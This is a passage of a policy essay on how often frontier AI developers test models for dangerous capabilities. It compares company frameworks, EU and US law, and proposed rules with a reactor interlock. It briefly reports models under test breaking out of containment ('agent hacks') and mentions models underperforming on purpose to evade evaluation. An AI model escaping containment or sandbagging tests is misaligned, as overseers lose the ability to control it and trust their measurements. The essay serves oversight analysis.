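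Sceptics reply that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If every generation needs twice as much research as the one before, the doubled speed only cancels the extra work, and each generation still takes 12 months. Researchers also spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips. If waiting accounts for 6 of the 12 months, even an infinitely fast researcher could only halve the total. A fivefold acceleration, OpenAI's indicator for Critical self-improvement, would require waiting to take up no more than a fifth of the time.

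Those who expect rapid acceleration can answer that AI would also get more out of each chip, by choosing better experiments or finding ways to run them on smaller models. That is plausible, but the outcome would then depend on how well results from small experiments hold up at full size, and so far they have held up in some cases but not in others.

Even by the sceptics' figures, developers could lose enough time to make their present procedures too slow, without any runaway self-improvement. Eight weeks of preparation takes up about 15 percent of a 12-month generation, 31 percent of a 6-month one, and 77 percent of one that is five times as fast as the 12-month generation.

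AI could speed up the safety work too. OpenAI is investing in using its own models to test its isolation barriers continuously against simulated attacks. If testing and safeguards sped up as much as research, they would still take the same share of the time in each generation. But some steps depend on people outside the company. Anthropic found its three incidents within two days of starting to look, but when it published its account six days later, it had still been unable to reach one of the affected organisations.

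## What company frameworks and laws require

AI companies test for dangerous capabilities mainly because their own policies require it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such policies, nine of which cover how often to run the tests. The policies are voluntary, though some laws now require large developers to publish one and follow it. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all commit to testing their most capable models before release. None of the three has promised to halt a training run if it cannot show that its tests would detect a dangerous capability in time.

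### Google's alert thresholds

Google runs its full assessment on a new frontier model before the first release outside the company. It checks later versions when a round of post-training ends, and repeats the full assessment if the model has improved enough to undermine the original reasons for accepting the risk. It may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. Earlier in development, it examines checkpoints "as appropriate", with no fixed interval. In the 2025 version of the framework, which was slightly more specific, Google DeepMind said it would, where appropriate, assess the likely risks of models that might be exceptionally capable "before and during training".

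The assessment relies on what Google calls early warning evaluations. Staff try to give the model the tools and computing power that outsiders would probably use. They may test more often if progress is so fast that the margin below the main threshold looks too small. Google does not commit to checking that scores start to rise while a model is still below that threshold.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff work out how close it is to the main threshold, analyse the risk and write a response plan. Most plans involve stronger safeguards. If the model is far from the main threshold and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. Changing it is a reasonable response to a false alarm, much like resetting the automatic rod that tripped too early at Chicago, but the people who decide that the alarm was false work for the company that wants to go ahead.

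This has happened at least once. Google reported in its 2025 documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the main threshold. It responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

Google's rule differs most from the reactor rule when the measured signal is low. If the assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the capability levels, Google treats the risk as acceptable for further development and release. Reactor operators, by contrast, may not continue a startup when the neutron count is too low.

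A high score need not stop training either. Google must judge its safeguards adequate before releasing a model that has crossed a misuse threshold, but not before using it internally or training it further. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, Google must also make this judgment before high-risk internal use. Only the requirement to protect the weights from theft extends to continued development. An unnamed "governance function" inside the company makes these decisions, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the framework's section on governance thin.

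### Anthropic's retreat from a fixed margin

Anthropic's testing schedule once had a numerical safety margin. Its first policy, from 2023, required tests every three months and each time effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) grew fourfold. The tests also had to leave a buffer, so that a model that passed would still be below the threshold after a sixfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute were all that mattered, fourfold growth between tests would still leave a factor of 1.5 to spare.

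In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of this. Its latest round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and they had no technique that could predict a buffer with confidence. Anthropic thought the danger was minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly, but said numerical predictions might become necessary later.

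Anthropic's 2024 revision extended the three-month testing interval to six months and dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of better testing. The revision was stricter in one respect, because Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and a lack of alarming results was no longer enough. This requirement was closer to the reactor rule than anything in Google's framework.

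Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the current version, in force since July, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy sets no interval for tests during training.

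That same February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to describe the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. OpenAI also acted before resolving its doubts when it tightened security before deciding whether Astra was at the Critical level.

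Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Both bodies must explicitly approve the decision if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. The current version commits it to delay in only two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close behind. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In other situations, Anthropic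 would "strongly consider" a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better to be honest about such limits than to retain commitments nobody will follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic can still choose to slow down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a training delay on 30 November 2026. The company is putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up. These are large concessions for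 a company racing its competitors, but management chose them and can presumably reverse them.

### OpenAI's framework and the wording of promises

OpenAI used to have the shortest testing interval of the three companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, reports that it was every doubling of effective compute, compared with every fourfold increase at Anthropic and every sixfold increase at Google. Over a 64-fold increase, those intervals would require six tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google.

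Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company is revising, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to follow them, and a board committee oversees its decisions.

Outsiders have found it hard to tell what many of these policies would require a company to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, finance and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall from a full score comes from companies not matching promises that a competitor has already made.

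Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pauses, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. Vague wording is a particular problem for a testing rule, because a developer that promises to test "as appropriate" can miss a warning without breaking its promise. The scores are based on written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its score, and several policies have changed since.

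### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where they can see more than the published scores. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic committed to this voluntarily. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

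OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of a weapons test might help somebody build a weapon. But readers may need the same details to judge whether the test was sound. Delays also matter more during training than after it. A month is about a quarter of a 16-week run, so a report published a month late would describe a model that further training had already changed.

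An evaluator with this kind of access could ask to see whether the score on a cyberattack test had changed as earlier models improved, which is the evidence a registration rule would require. The evaluator could then publish an unfavourable answer, which may embarrass a company into acting but does not block anything.

### What is already law

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act binds companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers them a way to comply. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that signing the Code is voluntary, but that a company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's obligations.

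Companies that sign must define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that none of their current models has reached, and estimate when a model might pass the highest tier. They must also carry out lighter evaluations, including during training, at "trigger points" that they set themselves according to the computing power used, the stage of development or the number of people with access.

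The Code comes closer than the companies' own frameworks to requiring that a test works. Its safety and security chapter calls for evaluations with high scientific rigour and for elicitation good enough to reduce the risk that a model underperforms by accident or on purpose. Signatories may continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a safety margin. A company could meet these standards with a test that measures a finished model well but gives no early warning.

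Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these companies. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power over models during training is less certain. After the break-ins by models under test, it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the Commission has the least power over a model during training, when an early warning would be most useful.

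California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Zhang and colleagues describe it as requiring every large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company assesses dangerous capabilities and what it will do when a model passes a threshold, but the company decides when and how to test. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements.

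SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. The law may also discourage precise promises, because a promise to test when appropriate is much harder to break than a promise to test at every doubling of effective compute, which a company can break by missing one test. The fine is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run, so damage to a company's reputation probably matters more.

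### What is only proposed

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

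Amodei proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to control the overall pace. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait.

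A more demanding published proposal would have state or international inspectors oversee every training run above a certain size. The inspectors would be specialists in evaluating such runs, with no conflict of interest with the developer. They would test the model for dangerous capabilities at various points during the run, using a fixed share of its computing budget. They could pause the run at any time if they saw evidence that the model was becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place, and the developer could appeal.

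The proposal would forbid by default any run above a second, higher limit. To go ahead, a developer would need the support of a supermajority of an expert board and the unanimous consent of the participating governments. To stop companies from splitting a large run into smaller ones, the proposal would count all the computing behind a model, including the computing used for any earlier models it was built from or that generated its training data. Both limits would rise slightly every day so that ending a restriction would not cause a sudden jump in capability. They would fall quickly if someone found a more efficient way to train.

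### How these rules compare with an interlock

The table compares the main rules with a reactor's count-rate interlock. This comparison is an aid to analysis and does not come from any of the works named here.

| Rule | Status | When testing must happen | Who or what can stop the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's framework | Voluntary | Before first outside release, and otherwise "as appropriate" | Google |
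| Anthropic's policy | Voluntary | No fixed interval during training | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI's framework | Voluntary | Before release | OpenAI's leadership |
| EU AI Act and Code | Law, with a voluntary code for complying | Before release and at trigger points the company sets | The company, and the Commission for sales in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Law | As the company's own framework provides | The company, though the state can seek fines |
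| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Before release | A federal regulator |
| Run inspectors | Proposed | At various points during a run | The inspectors |
| Count-rate interlock | Binding on the plant | Before and during rod withdrawal | The interlock itself |

The interlock blocks rod withdrawal when the reading is missing, and nobody has to argue for stopping. Under nearly all the AI rules, someone must find evidence of danger and then persuade an executive or an official to act on it. Even the inspectors in the proposal above would need evidence that the model was becoming dangerous. If their test could not detect the capability, they would have no grounds for a pause, and the run would continue.

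Anthropic's 14-day wait blocks a step by default, but time alone lifts the block. The wait gives staff a chance to test a model before putting it to work, much as reactor operators wait for the neutron count to settle. But an operator with a dead detector would still have no reading after two weeks. OpenAI's 30-minute rule also makes a pause the default, but only after a severe alert.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes something nearer to an interlock for a hypothetical AI project run by the US government. Developers would need a positive argument for safety before passing each formal checkpoint, and a board with legal authority would have to approve major steps such as training a new model. The board would receive reports at regular intervals, after set increases in effective compute, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold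 for a halt. Technical staff and leaders could each call an emergency pause.

The project would also need a fast channel for urgent warnings. Hastings-Woodhouse models this on a system the US government set up in 1959 to carry critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, the system cut the typical delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel might have helped OpenAI act on the first sign of trouble in May 2026, but it can only carry warnings that somebody has already recognised.

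### Objections to a legal requirement

The most practical objection to requiring frequent full assessments is that thorough tests need scarce experts and computing power. Anthropic found that a demanding schedule made its tests worse, and a law that required a full assessment every few weeks could produce hurried results.

Supporters can reply that most tests during training need not be thorough. The EU Code already pairs full evaluations with lighter ones at trigger points, and limiting tests to a fixed share of computing would cap part of the expense. Anthropic's first policy mentioned using 1 percent of compute for elicitation, which in a 16-week run is about one day of computing. That does not include the experts' time or the cost of waiting for results, which could be much larger.

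Stopping a run for every false alarm would be expensive, and companies would soon resent the rule or work around it. A graded response avoids most of this. Crossing Google's alert thresholds leads first to closer analysis, and crossing Hastings-Woodhouse's reporting level leads to a report. A regulator could require a pause only when closer analysis fails to settle the matter. Someone other than the developer should probably decide when to change a threshold that keeps setting off alarms, because a threshold raised after every alarm will eventually be too high to give any warning.

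The objection about competition is harder to answer. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on leading models. Google likewise believes that some safeguards are much less effective unless the whole industry adopts them. One developer's weak safeguards can also lower another's standards, since Google counts weak safeguards on a rival's equally capable model as a reason to think its own release adds little risk.

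This is a good argument for a law that applies to every developer, rather than relying on voluntary promises. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should probably govern all the relevant companies. But a national law cannot bind foreign developers. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he supports compulsory testing, which is a much smaller burden.

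Zhang and colleagues report that China already requires security assessments before companies release many public AI services, although these focus more on content and ordinary security than on catastrophic risks. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI uses "yellow lines" as early warnings, much like Google's alert thresholds, and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

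The last objection is that the tests are not good enough to mandate. Anthropic abandoned its sixfold buffer because the science could not support one, but a law written in 2023 might have made that buffer mandatory. Companies would then have spent money meeting a requirement nobody could justify, and a model might have passed while still close to the threshold.

A law could let developers choose their own tests if they show that the tests respond to the capability, as the NRC accepted a lower count rate from plants that could show a cleaner signal. The objection is also odd coming from developers who use low scores from these same tests to justify a release, because if the tests are too poor for a regulator to use, they are also too poor to support that decision.

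Sometimes there may be no test that can meet the standard, for example when a capability has no known precursor. A strict regulator would then have to forbid the training run, or at least require full safeguards from the start. If a more lenient regulator accepted a weak demonstration instead, the developer would continue training with a certified test that might not detect anything.
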